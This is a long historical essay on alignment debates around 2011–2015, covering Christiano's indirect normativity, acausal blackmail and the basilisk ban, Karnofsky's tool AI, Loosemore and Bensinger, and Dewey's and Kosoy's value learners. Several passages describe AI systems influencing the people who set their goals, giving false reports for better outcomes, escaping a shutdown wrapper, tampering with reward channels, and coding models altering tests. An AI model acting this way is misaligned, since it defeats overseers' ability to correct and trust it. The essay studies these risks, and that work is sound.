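Even if the AI can get by with guesses, it may try to improve them. One commenter accepted that the AI doesn't in principle have to run the calculation, but thought it might do so in practice and use up the universe for computing power. Another added that it might use people's minds for the computation.

The design gives some protection against this, because the AI measures the harm done by computing with the same number u it is trying to raise. Suppose it can expect a score of 0.90 with its present guesses. Turning the Earth into processors would improve its choices enough to raise the score to 0.99 if the Earth were worth nothing. If the AI expects the person in the calculation to subtract just 0.1 for the loss of the Earth, the score would be 0.89, so the AI does better to keep using its present guesses.

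That works if the AI already has a fairly good idea of what the person would mind. It may not early on, when more computing looks most useful. It could destroy something valuable while finding out that it was valuable.

### Whether the AI can trace its goal to a person

The AI's goal is defined only in mathematics, so the AI also has to realize that the goal is about a person. Unless it infers from its knowledge of the world that a human typed the log, it has no reason to study people to learn about H. One commenter had doubts about this step and wanted to check whether particular models of updateless decision theory (UDT) could make the inference.

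The commenter thought the AI would need something like the universal prior even to understand how to build infrastructure. With such a prior, it could probably also work out where its utility function came from. But it was unclear whether an AI with a complicated utility function would adopt the prior.

One commenter suggested that the AI could ask the hypothetical person which prior to use. The reply was that nobody knows what the prior should range over, or whether probabilities are the right tool. The first version of the AI must start from principles that are good enough at the beginning and open to fundamental correction later.

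This is circular, since the AI needs a prior to estimate which prior the person would recommend. The circularity isn't necessarily a problem, because a poor prior can still lead the AI to a better one if it is roughly right about what the person would recommend. But a prior that gives most of its weight to hostile simulators would lead the AI to a bad prior, which it would then trust.

### Influence on the simulated person

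The longest exchange was about an objection involving acausal control, LessWrong's term for influence without physical contact. If one agent can work out exactly what another will do, the second agent's choice affects the first.

Christiano's first version relies on the AI influencing the person, who bases the number u on what the AI does. A commenter pointed out that the AI might influence the person in the same way earlier, while they are still deciding what to reward.

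Let π be the AI's policy and D the scoring rule that the person settles on. The intended arrangement is

u = D(π), where the person chooses D without regard to what the AI wants.

If thinking about the AI changes the rule, then D also depends on π:

u = D_π(π)

Suppose a strict rule gives 0.9 to a flourishing world and 0 to a world of paperclips, while a lax rule gives 1 to everything. Under the strict rule, the AI does best by creating a flourishing world. But any policy that would induce the person to adopt the lax rule earns the AI a score of 1, however many paperclips it makes. On further thought, the commenter called this a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the person is supposed to output.

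The respondent answered that the simulated program should take no input from the AI and should output its result blindly, and described this as the reverse of the usual AI-box problem, in which people try to keep a dangerous AI inside the box. Here the people are inside and have to keep the AI out. They must not run the outer AI within the simulation, for the same reason they must not run any other unsafe AI there.

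Another comment pointed out that the people inside can't keep the AI out forever. Once they are powerful enough, they let it in, or write a utility function that refers to it, because that is how they control it. After some confusion about terms, a participant distinguished controlling the score, which the AI is supposed to do, from controlling the people who define the score.

Another comment suggested that Christiano regarded this line as a rule of thumb, which the people inside might drop once they understood enough theory. They could partially simulate the AI to see how it would react to different definitions. They might not even need a definition of human values if they could find a goal that would make the AI rewrite itself into a friendly one.

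Cutting off input stops messages from the AI, but the person can still think about the AI unprompted, and their computer makes such thoughts very accurate. Safety therefore depends on the person finishing the scoring rule before examining the AI. This is easier in the variant where the person returns a utility function over outcomes, since they have less need to examine the AI at all, but both versions rely on the person to follow that order.

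Chris Olah later had an idea for building the restraint into the AI itself, and *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives it a formal definition. Let C be the reward an AI receives and B the source code of the program that determines the reward. The AI should try to increase C but have no incentive to tamper with B. The proposal evaluates a distribution over actions, d′, against another distribution, d:

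v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)), and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The notation do(A) means that A is set to a certain value, not merely observed. The formula has two separate actions. The code B depends on A, and the reward C depends on A′ and B. If the AI chooses d′ while d stays fixed, it gets no reward for changing the code, so it has no reason to do so.

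In Christiano's design, the scoring rule D would replace B. But the formula describes physical causes and effects, and nothing the AI does physically affects the simulated person. The formula would need a counterpart for influence through reasoning, a kind of influence that a UDT agent is built to take into account.

### The blackmail argument of August 2013

In August 2013 Slepnev announced on LessWrong that there was a new argument against Christiano's approach, which Slepnev had just discussed with Christiano, who agreed that it was serious. Slepnev called the argument only X because it involved "basilisks", a forbidden topic on the site. Slepnev followed the rule but asked Yudkowsky to reconsider it, and added that anyone who understood both subjects could work out X in about five minutes.

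LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains where the rule came from. In July 2010 a user called Roko argued that a future AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the dangers facing humanity and didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. Roko meant this as an argument against building an AI that follows CEV. Most commenters rejected the argument, since an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject.

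The threat involves two agents, Alice now and Bob in the future. Bob's source code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows the code, so the threat can affect her before Bob exists. If Bob uses standard causal decision theory, she can ignore him, because he will see that hurting her cannot change what she did. If he instead uses UDT or timeless decision theory (TDT), a related theory by Yudkowsky, he may treat his choice and Alice's accurate prediction of it as linked, which could give him a reason to carry out the threat.

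Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough about any such AI to be in Alice's position. Bob would also much rather have Alice believe the threat than spend resources carrying it out, so she would need very detailed knowledge to be sure he was not bluffing.

This suggests one way to combine the two subjects, though Slepnev's post does not confirm that it is X. Ignorance protects ordinary people from such threats, but the person in Christiano's calculation has unlimited time and an enormous computer, and could model a distant superintelligence in enough detail for a threat to work. They are also an attractive target because their output becomes the goal of a powerful AI. A blackmailer who got them to change that output would control the AI without any direct contact with it.

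Yudkowsky didn't know which problem Slepnev had in mind, but thought it was very probably either harmless or something he had thought of years before. He thought Christiano's approach was on the wrong track regardless. He agreed that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take over an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. But he argued that this applies to every AI that ends up with a logical decision theory, the family that includes TDT and UDT, however its goal is defined. Causal agents are vulnerable too if they meet others who can make credible commitments. Participants in MIRI's workshops were already trying to find a "no-blackmail equilibrium", in which nobody can gain by making threats.

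Such an equilibrium would remove the incentive to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and would have to spend $10 to carry out the threat. If the victim pays with probability p, the blackmailer expects to gain 100p − 10(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is greater than 1/11. A victim who is known to refuse every time is therefore not worth threatening. This policy is hard to define for agents that reason about each other's reasoning. According to LessWrong, nobody has defined it formally, but nobody has formally shown that logical decision theories give in to blackmail either.

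Yudkowsky's reply shows that other designs are also vulnerable to blackmail, but the consequences may still be worse in Christiano's. An AI with a fixed goal that gives in to a threat loses some of what it wants but keeps the same goal. In Christiano's design, a person determines the goal, and if that person gives in, the AI may work for the blackmailer for the rest of its existence.

A commenter whose own version of indirect normativity used emulations of human researchers was less worried. The commenter argued that the emulated researchers could notice any problem that people can notice now, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they knew how to do it well. Only problems with no solution would then be critical for the goal definition. The commenter thought it more plausible that the outer AI, which starts with whatever decision theory its programmers gave it, would lose a bargaining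 game and abandon the goal. That was a reason to study bargaining before building the AI, much as Yudkowsky was proposing. The argument about the emulated researchers, however, assumes that they would recognize a dangerous line of thought before following it too far.

The same commenter doubted that one could formally distinguish blackmail from ordinary hard bargaining. If that doubt is correct, a rule against giving in to blackmail is hard to state. In a later discussion of competing commitments, Yudkowsky described a response that works without the distinction. Two agents have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. The other thinks $5 is fair, so it agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5.

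### The effect of the moderation rule

Slepnev believed somebody might have found X earlier if more LessWrong users had understood basilisks. The essay had been out for sixteen months. The rule explains only some of the silence in that time. One commenter had thought of what seemed to be the same argument and blamed the rule for keeping it off the site. Another had thought of it while reading the essay but said nothing, assuming Christiano already knew.

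Under Yudkowsky's restrictions on discussing X, readers in August 2013 exchanged hints and offered to explain things in private messages. One reader found this confusing and painful, and proposed moving to a separate thread that the restrictions did not cover. Another worked out a general version of the argument and considered it too speculative to be the biggest problem with Christiano's proposal. But because X had not been stated publicly, it was hard to tell whether people were judging the same argument. For most readers, the best evidence that X was serious was Christiano's agreement that it was.

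Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko was right. He had deleted the post because some unknown variant of the idea might be dangerous, and because he thought nobody could benefit from reading about such ideas. The second reason did not apply to people designing an AI, because an argument that could frighten readers for no purpose could also reveal a design flaw that the designers needed to know about. One participant in the 2013 thread said that they could usually talk people out of their fear of basilisks, but hoped that nobody would build an AI that seemed vulnerable to basilisks. They thought open discussion would help.

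The ban also failed to stop discussion of the subject. Other websites covered it, and some reported that LessWrong users believed Roko's argument. The users were not free to correct this on their own site. Yudkowsky later described his first reaction as foolish, and the site eventually lifted the ban.

People who knew each other could still talk despite the rule. Slepnev had already explained X to Christiano in private, and both attended MIRI's workshop the following month. Readers without these contacts had to work out the argument themselves or ask for it by private message.

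## Outside proposals that MIRI rejected, 2012–2013

Christiano's definition drew much criticism, but MIRI kept inviting him to its workshops. Holden Karnofsky and Richard Loosemore both thought MIRI was worrying about the wrong kind of machine. They presented their own ideas about safe AI to much the same readers, but had little effect on what MIRI did.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. On 11 May 2012 he responded on LessWrong with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

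Karnofsky did not believe that a Friendly AI would be safe. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 percent even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI's utility function was acceptable and a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked it. He thought the argument might contain a mistake or use a wrong definition of safety. Wei Dai, whom Karnofsky quoted, had pointed out that cryptographers still make both kinds of error after decades of practice. Karnofsky also objected that nobody could test the theory before everything depended on it.

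He thought ordinary software pointed to a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent:

Agent: find the action A that scores highest on a measure P, given the data D. Then carry out A.

Tool: find the action A that scores highest on P, given D. Then show the user A, its likely effects and the best alternatives.

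A tool and an agent do the same calculation. If programmers can separate that calculation from acting on the result, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an "oracle", which in the institute's writings usually meant an agent that people had confined and made to answer questions. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. People could even use a tool to work out how to build a safe agent.

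Some people had told Karnofsky that a powerful AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others worried that a tool might do something dangerous to get more data. By his definition, a tool works from the data it already has, though it can recommend collecting more. He had also heard that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of competitors. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, and that this danger called for security measures instead.

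Holden Karnofsky had already discussed the tool AI idea at length with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute (SI), in an exchange released by GiveWell (2011). It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing about it. Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft of Karnofsky's post, more or less admitted this when he listed the part about tools among the complaints that were "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

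### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong within a few months. He examined a short program Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the result of every possible action and reports the best action. Nobody knew how to build any of the four parts this required: understanding the user, modelling the world, searching for a plan and explaining it.

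No program can try every possible action, and Google Maps does not try every route. Yudkowsky used Rubik's cube to show how hard planning can be even when the effect of each move is perfectly clear. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. A planner that could beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would have little in common with Google Maps.

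Explaining the plan might be just as hard. The full explanation of a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of positions. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and its users might have to trust it because they couldn't check that the protein would even fold correctly.

The programmers could tell the program to prefer explanations that people understand, but it would then need a measure of a good explanation, and that measure can go wrong too. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program answers that they will certainly die soon. The person believes it and takes their own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

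Rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate reports leads to a different failure. If an honest report would lead the user to do something worth 0.7, and a false one to do something worth 0.9, a program that chooses reports by their results will give the false one. Karnofsky could reply that his tool has a fixed display and does not choose its words for their effect. That reply works for road maps, but a fixed display may not help someone who has to understand a plan for curing cancer.

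Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds because a human would slow them down.

He did concede that a tool might be the best design, and that a program that never modified itself would save its designers some work. He had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain by having to approve an AI's suggestions. His main claim was that someone has to compare the risks of different designs, and that this takes the same specialists whether they end up building a tool or an agent.

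Karnofsky found it plausible that general AI would need a substantially different approach from ordinary software. He asked for examples of existing programs where the tool approach had failed and the developers had needed a proof of safety beforehand. In the same exchange, his opponent brought up the winning entry in Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and so would make its predictions hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of explaining them, but neither of them had checked.

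Muehlhauser defended the institute separately in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. In the discussion that followed, he argued that Karnofsky's objection to Friendly AI depended on his case for tool AI. This seems right, because if a Friendly agent would very probably fail, that is a reason to do more research unless there is a way to avoid building agents.

One reader thought Yudkowsky had missed the point, because Karnofsky was asking the institute to investigate tools as a possibly safer kind of AI, not presenting a finished design. Yudkowsky's objections show that a powerful tool would be hard to make safe, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent.

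### Understanding and caring

Loosemore, who worked at Wells College in New York State, objected to a popular story in the field in which a superintelligence told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He first criticised it in an online article and later, at greater length, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He thought a machine too clever for anyone to stop could not also believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose.

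Loosemore blamed the story on an old-fashioned picture of AI, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and maximizes an explicit utility function. He argued that people who told such stories assumed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine that has reached a conclusion won't reconsider it, even when there are signs that its reasoning went wrong. In his view, a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be off and that it has to cut its searches short. When the programmers protest about the drip, it should take this as evidence of a fault. He expected even a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

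Loosemore called the proposed system a swarm relaxation intelligence. In it, huge numbers of simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, and no single line of code determines the goal. He pointed out that nobody had built a logic-based machine with human-level general intelligence, whereas the world's population of about seven billion people were already swarm relaxation intelligences.

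Rob Bensinger, writing as RobbBB, replied to the original article in a 2013 LessWrong post. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers meant, but argued that understanding people's wishes does not give a machine the goal of fulfilling them.

Suppose the code gives a score of 1 to a world of people on drips and 0.6 to a flourishing one. The AI is 99.9 percent sure that its programmers would be horrified by the drips. It still picks the drips, because it compares only the two scores. Its belief about the programmers would affect the choice only if the code made it maximize whatever they had meant.

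Bensinger granted that code which made an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would solve the whole problem. But he argued that the programmers have to write the first version, the "seed", before there is a superintelligence to interpret their words. They would need to define exactly for it what counts as meaning something, which might turn out to be ten thousand separate problems and might even be harder than defining human preferences directly. If they got the definition slightly wrong, the seed would grow into something that understood the mistake perfectly and had no reason to correct it.

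Loosemore complained that this was a red herring. He had proposed that the AI check every plan against the programmers' verbal description of the goal and shut down for adjustment if the two did not match. Since this check was part of the goal, the AI would want to carry it out. Another commenter defended a similar design, in which the machine learns what "friendly" means as part of learning English, and people test its understanding along the way.

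Nobody could say how to program the check. One critic observed that a strict version would stop the AI every time it tried anything new, while a loose one would miss some of the actions people hate. To tell harmless surprises from terrible ones, the AI would already need the human values that the programmers were trying to put in. Loosemore assumed that this part would be straightforward, but Bensinger thought it was most of the work. Loosemore's claim that a bad design would repair itself is even weaker, because a machine that treats its reasoning as fallible can recheck it carefully and still calculate that drips score highest.

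Loosemore protested that readers were downvoting his comments in a discussion of his own article so fast that they sank to the bottom of the page or disappeared, and that Yudkowsky had insulted him. Someone explained that the site collapsed any comment scoring −4 or lower, that readers could reopen it with a click, and that some of Yudkowsky's comments had collapsed too. The same person attributed the downvotes to Loosemore's tone, which they considered histrionic. When Loosemore later posted the longer essay on LessWrong, he found most of the comments constructive but still lost 13 points of karma, the site's measure of reputation, in a couple of days.

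Another user had once urged him to open an account under a false name and make his technical points without mentioning his credentials or censorship. That would have helped show whether people were voting on his arguments or on him. The votes made his side of the debate harder to follow, but it did get an answer in a long essay by Bensinger, which drew nearly 500 comments.

### MIRI's standard, in its own words

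In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (a machine-learning student) and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), shows what MIRI expected of a proposal.

Yudkowsky wanted safety in the design from the start. He knew of no way to turn a powerful AI "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly one, and he did not count on anyone finding such a technique. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, whose designers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee certain behaviour. He thought the quickest route to general AI was probably a huge patchwork of machine-learning programs, which would be very different from such an architecture. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale. He thought that the more safety research people do, the later in a system's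 development they can apply it.

Amodei asked about a learned vision system that Google might sell in ten or twenty years. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put one inside a Friendly AI, provided that people understood its learning algorithm and the system only supplied beliefs. He was far more worried about learned programs that chose actions, especially when those actions included changing the AI's own code. A false belief eventually gets corrected because it leads to failed predictions, but if an error changes a tenth of the AI's values, the AI gets no such evidence that anything is wrong.

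For the same reason, Yudkowsky did not think testing was enough. If a thousand draws from a well-mixed barrel turned up no failures, he was content to bet on the next draw. But a superintelligence in the real world faces different conditions from those in its tests. An AI that wants smiles will make people happy as long as that is the only way to get smiles. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it will do that instead, so even after 10,000 successful tests the programmers would not know what it had been aiming for.

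Amodei and Steinhardt found this AI strangely brittle. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI coped well and had achieved its goal both before and after the change. He wanted something like a proof at the core of self-modification, because a small chance of error at every step would add up. He accepted probabilistic reasoning about the outside world.

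Yudkowsky also expected people to attack their own ideas, as computer security experts do, and complained that hardly anyone did this with Friendly AI. He gave Karnofsky's map-like AI as an example. Karnofsky objected that he had never proposed building one. He said he had looked for flaws, asked others, failed to understand their answers and published the idea so that somebody would address it. He also thought Friendly AI was so hard that people had almost no chance without better tools. Yudkowsky said he found such disclaimers unconvincing.

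But Yudkowsky now conceded more than he had in 2012. He said an AI with no goals at all might be possible, though it would take perhaps 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly one because it could not help design itself. This surprised Amodei, who had not realized that Yudkowsky's objection was partly about time.

Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge people by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious and settled. Yudkowsky could see why it looked that way from outside. Steinhardt also thought that the proposals newcomers made in their first hundred hours were a poor guide to their ability.

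### Weak arguments or poor fit?

MIRI rejected Loosemore's proposal largely because his arguments were weak. He never explained why a machine should treat its programmers' disapproval as evidence of its own mistake, and Bensinger pointed out this gap. Karnofsky's proposal also had a gap, in the seemingly harmless step where the tool explains its plan.

That is probably not the full explanation, because stronger versions of the same ideas did not change MIRI's direction either. Steinhardt and Amodei presented some at the 2013 meeting and won concessions about vision systems and goal-free AI. But Steinhardt repeatedly met the assumption that a powerful AI would be an agent maximizing expected utility. When Yudkowsky asked for an agent that lets people switch it off, Steinhardt suggested wrapping any program in code that halts it on a signal. Yudkowsky objected that the wrapper was only a feature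 of the machine running the agent, and that the agent would build itself a new machine without it as soon as it could. That is a good objection if the AI maximizes expected utility, but Steinhardt doubted that it would.

At the same meeting, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano still thought it useful to ask what a person in a room would conclude after a hundred years, which Yudkowsky thought missed the fundamental question. Yet he praised Christiano's mathematical work on self-reference as just the sort of thing MIRI needed. One of MIRI's favourite problems was how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky valued this problem largely because it was defined clearly enough for other people to work on, even if no real AI ever depended on it. So an outsider whose proposal was rejected could still keep MIRI's interest by producing mathematics it could use, but Karnofsky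 and Loosemore had none to offer. A similar preference for formal problems later led to complaints about the scope of MIRI's research forum.

MIRI's view of AI also left it poorly equipped to judge systems that learn. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought neural networks had "lost", but Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

Steinhardt was right, and the language models of 2025 and 2026 are neural networks. They learned what ordinary instructions mean from large amounts of text, without anyone first writing a theory of meaning. A model asked to make everybody happy can explain why compulsory drugs would be a terrible way to do it. This favours Loosemore's guess about architecture and makes Bensinger's ten thousand problems of meaning look like much less of an obstacle. A later LessWrong commenter objected that Bensinger's argument assumed a hand-coded utility function and so did not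 apply to language models.

That goes too far, because the models' understanding did not make them obedient. Developers had to train them separately to follow instructions, and the training is imperfect. Coding models have sometimes tampered with the tests that check their work, even though they could have said that the user wanted a working program. They also don't repair their own motives when they notice such a conflict, although Loosemore predicted that they would. Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring has held up better than his account of why caring would be hard to program.

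The record on tool AI is just as mixed. Early chatbots came close to what Karnofsky described, since they produced text and left the user to decide what to do with it. The same model could also act if someone connected it to other software, so producing an answer and acting on it were separable. But companies had good commercial reasons to combine the two, much as Yudkowsky's examples of cars and trading programs suggested, and by 2026 models routinely ran code and carried out long tasks by themselves. One commenter, writing after the language model GPT-3 appeared, had already concluded that agency was hard to keep out of any capable system.

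Developers now train large learned systems that nobody fully understands to behave well enough for daily use by enormous numbers of people. Yudkowsky doubted that such training would still work once a system became much more capable than the people testing it and could change its own code. Good behaviour in today's models is the kind of evidence he said would not settle that question.

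## Definitions of an agent that learns values, 2011–2015

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky warned that an AI with an error in its values gets no evidence that anything is wrong. In *Learning what to value* (2011), Daniel Dewey had already proposed an agent that would get such evidence. The agent would have a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one, and would learn from experience how much weight each deserves. People in the field call such an agent a value learner.

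### Dewey's equation

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize a reward signal. Dewey wanted an alternative. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 21* (2015), written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares a reinforcement learner with a value learner using the example of an owner who says "friendly". A reinforcement learner that gets its reward from this word will try to make the owner say it as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence of what the owner values, and the word is poor evidence if the agent pressured the owner into saying it. The value learner might do something it expects the owner not to call friendly, if everything it has learned supports the action.

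Dewey's agent chooses the action y that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ_h P(h | past, y) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The past is everything the agent has done and observed so far. Each h is a complete history that begins with the past, continues with the action y, and runs to some final step. P(h | past, y) is the probability that h will occur, given the past and y. Each U is a candidate utility function, and U(h) is the number it assigns to h. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right candidate, given h.

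Suppose a gardening robot can mow a meadow or leave it alone. It has two candidates for its owner's utility function, "tidy" and "wild", and at first gives each a probability of 0.5. Then the owner admires some butterflies. The robot assigns this a probability of 0.8 if the owner likes wild gardens and 0.2 if the owner likes tidy ones, so it raises the probability of "wild" to 0.8.

| Action | Utility if "tidy" is right | Utility if "wild" is right | Expected utility before the remark | Expected utility after it |
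|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mow | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |

The remark changes the robot's choice from mowing to leaving the meadow alone. Without the remark, the robot could have asked the owner. If the answer would settle the matter, asking first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, while mowing at once has an expected utility of 5. The robot has this reason to ask because the h in P(U | h) includes evidence it has yet to see.

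Dewey left the most important parts for others to fill in. Someone has to choose the candidates, and if the right one is missing, evidence can't add it. Someone also has to choose the prior, which is each candidate's starting probability. One of the open research questions in Grace's post is what kind of prior over what kind of value functions a value learner should have.

The candidates also need a common scale. Multiplying all the "tidy" numbers by ten doesn't change the preferences they describe, but mowing would then be worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 after the remark, so the robot would mow.

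The largest gap is the lack of a rule for what counts as evidence. Nothing in the equation connects the owner's remarks, or anything else the agent observes, to one candidate rather than another. A designer could define P(U | h) so that whatever the owner says is treated as right, but then the agent might be able to influence what the owner says.

### Early responses

Tim Tyler (2011) recommended a draft of *Learning What to Value* to an internet discussion group in April, four months before the conference, in a post with the same title. He thought it was one of the most important papers on the philosophy of machine intelligence he had seen lately, and close to his own ideas. A LessWrong commenter claimed to have anticipated part of the paper but granted that the value learners were new. The commenter worried that an agent that learns its utility function from observations might still have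 some of the problems of reinforcement learning.

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, responded at the next conference in the series. He grouped Dewey's paper with two others from 2011 that used the mathematics of rational agents to study how an AI might fail its designers. He also discussed earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had concluded that an agent able to rewrite its own code would not change its utility function in ways that conflicted with the current one. It is therefore important to build the learning in from the start, since an agent with a fixed goal would have no reason to add it later. In a free online book, Hibbard (2014) proposed that an AI learn human values statistically.

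Other people worked on a more basic problem with Hutter's model AIXI, which maximizes a reward it receives as input and so would tamper with the input channel if it could. A LessWrong user called Anja replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's entire sequence of actions and observations. *A utility maximizing varient of aixi*, also on LessWrong, argues that such an agent still cannot care about anything it does not observe, and tries to define one that can. A value learner needs this ability too, because people care about many things it will not observe.

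Some attempts never became posts. One commenter had been thinking about value learners "on the occasional Saturday" and offered to email a document of notes. The person they were talking to declined to discuss it privately but said they would probably read a post. When the commenter asked how well-founded notes had to be for LessWrong, the other person replied that novelty, relevance and coherence mattered more, though readers would often berate a weak post for being ill-founded.

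### Kosoy's measure of intelligence

In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy wanted to define exactly what it means for an agent to be good at pursuing a given utility function, and then use the definition to work out a person's utility function. Dewey had instead started with candidate utility functions and left open how to recognize the right one.

Shane Legg and Hutter had already defined a measure of intelligence, roughly the average reward an agent would collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, one of Kosoy's early posts, criticizes this measure as Cartesian, meaning that it treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. Such an agent cannot represent the possibility that a falling anvil will destroy the computer it runs on.

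Kosoy's next post gave a revised measure. With A for the agent's program and U for a utility function whose values run from 0 to 1, it is

I(A, U) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ U(Y) | the program in X is A ] ] | N ]

Each E is an average over something uncertain. Y is the physical universe, and D stands for the possible laws that generate it, weighted by the universal prior. X is an idealized universe in which the agent's hardware always works to its specification N, and T stands for the possible laws of that universe, restricted to those that fit N. L covers uncertainty about the results of calculations nobody has carried out.

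I(A, U) is how good the physical universe is expected to be, judged by U, if the agent's makers settle on program A. The link between X and Y is logical rather than physically causal, as in UDT, because whatever settles the program in X is also evidence about the imperfect copies of the agent in Y. Anvils can fall on things only in Y, and a program that lets its real hardware be crushed gets a low score.

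The utility function has to apply to every possible universe, including ones with unfamiliar physics. Kosoy illustrated this with an agent that cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. If some cells in the real universe break the rules, the agent can apply its usual standard to the region where the rules hold and value the rest separately. Extending human values this way would be much harder, because nobody has written down the standard humans use.

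Few readers could follow the post. One reader, whose work Kosoy had built on, admitted putting it off for several days and compared reading it to memorizing an alphabet's worth of abbreviations. Kosoy rewrote the post, leaving the notation until the end, and asked that reader to try again.

### From a score to a person's values

If I(A, U) measures how well an agent A pursues a utility function U, one can hold A fixed and find the U that gives the best score. Kosoy suggested defining a person's utility function as the U for which the person is most likely to beat a randomly chosen agent. The advantage is that programmers would have to define only one general concept, an agent with a given utility function, and the AI could work out "fairness", "friendship" and other such concepts. Kosoy offered this as a research direction and did not claim to have the final formula.

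A critic doubted that people have utility functions. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also pay to find out during a holiday whether they got a job, although the news can't affect anything they do there. The critic saw nothing in what we know about the brain to suggest that it contains a hidden, pure utility function that people carry out badly. Kosoy answered that the news relieves an unpleasant uncertainty, which is a good thing to value, and that a poor choice does not prove the absence of a goal. The chess computer Deep Blue often played moves that were not the best, yet its goal was clearly to win.

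The comparison with Deep Blue is less helpful than it looks, because we know Deep Blue's goal from the people who built it and have no such source for a human being's goals.

The critic also pointed out that anyone can fit a utility function to any behaviour by adding enough detail. Dewey had proved something similar in 2011. For any program, we can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent does exactly what that program would do, and 0 to all others. The program then maximizes a utility function, but we have learned nothing about what the program is for. Kosoy agreed that the definition might have to favour simple utility functions.

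Simplicity does not solve the problem of human error. Under Kosoy's first criterion, mistakes that are regular enough count as a person's values. Suppose a woman wants to stop smoking but still smokes on eight days out of ten. She might outperform 97 percent of random agents if her goal is to smoke, but only 80 percent if it is to be healthy. Smoking would therefore be identified as her goal.

In a later exchange with Christiano, Kosoy answered by treating errors as the result of limited thinking time and mistaken starting beliefs. The example was a patient who is 90 percent sure that homeopathy works but has seen a trial in which the conventional pill did better. Without time to think, the patient doesn't connect the trial with the choice and takes the homeopathic pill, but would make the connection and take the conventional pill if given that time.

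Even if 90 of a patient's 100 observed choices are hurried, "wants homeopathic pills" is a poor explanation because it fails for the other ten, while "wants to recover, and needs time to understand what the trial means" fits all 100. The considered choices are therefore better evidence of the patient's values. Kosoy acknowledged that a procedure that can adjust both the values and the beliefs might overfit the data and get both wrong, but hoped the right formalism would strike a balance.

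Christiano asked what the method would infer from a committee. Kosoy showed that if the members choose a plan that no alternative would improve on for everyone, the method finds approximately a weighted sum of their utility functions. But hardly any real committee reaches such a plan. Christiano thought that assuming one avoided the difficulty, and he saw no way to recover the members' compromise except by predicting how they would reflect and then running that process. The objection is serious because doing so would turn utility inference back into Christiano's own 2012 proposal.

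Wei Dai raised the same issue using the example of an imaginary species whose members think their values depend on unsolved philosophical problems. Kosoy said the approach most resembled uploading some of them and simulating them until they solved the problems. It would model their rules of reasoning and deduce what they would conclude with enough time.

### Training on agents whose values are known

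Kosoy saw a practical advantage over the 2012 definition. Christiano's AI would have to reason about a simulation so long that no computer could run it. Kosoy's AI could practise inferring values, because programmers can invent agents and know what those agents are after. The training would go like this:

1. Pick a utility function V at random.
2. Create a simulated world and an agent that pursues V there, imperfectly.
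3. Show the learner a record of what the agent does.
4. Put the learner in a new situation and let it choose an action.
5. Score the action with V, which the learner never sees.

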